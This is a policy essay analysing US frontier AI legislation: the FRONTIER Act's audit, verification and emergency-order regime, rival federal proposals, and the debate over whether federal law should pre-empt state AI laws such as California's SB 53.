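Legislators can save time by copying industry practice, but companies may have designed that practice to suit themselves. Wong warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that governments may turn a company's "soft law" into hard law without the public deliberation that new rules normally receive. Legislators with little technical knowledge could come to depend on the companies for advice, in which case the companies would have influenced both the original rule and the decision to adopt it.

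The usual reply is that a voluntary rule has to go through a legislature before it binds anyone. California's legislators held hearings on SB 53 after a group of experts appointed by the governor had published a report and invited comments on a draft. Legislators can also change the voluntary rules they copy. Wong accepts that soft law is quicker to develop and easier to update, which matters for a technology that changes every few months.

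This is a good answer for SB 53's main duties, which legislators debated and voted on. It is less convincing for technical standards that a law adopts by reference. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the 143 members of the European committee writing AI standards. It also complained that developers had better access to the experts drafting the code of practice than campaigners did. Few members of the public have the time or knowledge to take part in such work, even when they are allowed to.

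The same could happen in the United States. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have to explain in its framework how it incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches, including those of industry. If the planned Standards Authority became the main source of such approaches, its three founders would have helped write part of what the law expects of their competitors. As a check, the bill would have a federal official set minimum requirements after inviting public comments. That official would need enough expert staff to know when the industry's standard was too weak.

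Legislators can also write voluntary practices into law too early. Khan argues that OpenAI's proposed federal framework reads like a list of duties but depends on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet. A law that required such evaluations would probably produce only paperwork. At this stage, voluntary work is most useful when companies let outsiders try different methods and publish the failures, so that legislators know which methods are ready to be required.

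### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should pass it only after narrowing its effect on state laws and strengthening federal powers.

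The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

1. **Every frontier developer** would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
2. **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual independent audit.
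3. **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time.

A company that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. If a verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. Defying a final order for all 90 days could cost $900 million, and a wilful violation would be a crime, whereas no voluntary arrangement has a comparable penalty.

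The bill would also close the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident by counting any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. Under that definition, the Hugging Face break-in would be much harder to leave unreported.

It also has weak points. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could justify a great deal of danger. Companies would still choose and pay their annual auditors, although neither could have a financial interest in the other. The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶-operation threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model built with less computing power would be exempt. A company could still weaken its framework as long as it met the federal minimum and published its reasons within 30 days.

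A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would rely less on what the industry already does. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release. The tests would give officials their own evidence, but officials would first need to build the capacity to run them.

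Beier and MacCarthy, writing for Brookings, want a federal law requiring a licence for every frontier model. Approved auditors would check the model against standards from a neutral technical agency, and serious violations could bring criminal penalties. If the government did not object to an audit within a fixed time, approval would be automatic. The deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a short-staffed licensing office might approve models by default, without reading their audits. Brookings discloses that Google is a donor and says the conclusions are the authors' own.

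### Federal pre-emption and the next Congress

The hardest bargain is over federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Companies dislike following different rules in different states. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But the states have produced all of the binding American rules on frontier safety so far. If Congress overrode those rules and left only the September accord, voluntary promises would have replaced law.

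In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump responded in December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed each such attempt to override state laws since then and contends that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so a lasting change would need Congress or the courts.

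The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would block a narrower set of state rules, those on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Its sponsors are targeting laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, so California's consumer-protection case against OpenAI would probably survive.

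This exchange would make sense if the federal duties were stronger and took effect. The bill's audits, verifiers and emergency orders go well beyond SB 53. But while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among the June draft's contents, the bill's text has no separate section on it. The bill would also prevent states from adding further safeguards, as Illinois did with audits. Beier and MacCarthy would limit pre-emption to biological and cybersecurity risks that threaten national security, and leave consumer protection, privacy and injury claims to the states.

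The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

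Even if Congress agreed quickly and passed the FRONTIER Act in June 2027, large developers would not have to publish their frameworks or hire auditors under it until June 2028, a year after it became law. Congress could fill that gap by keeping the state laws in force until then, which would add little burden for developers because they will already be following them. It could also make any pre-emption expire if the Commerce Department missed its deadlines for writing the federal rules, which would give companies a reason to want those rules finished.
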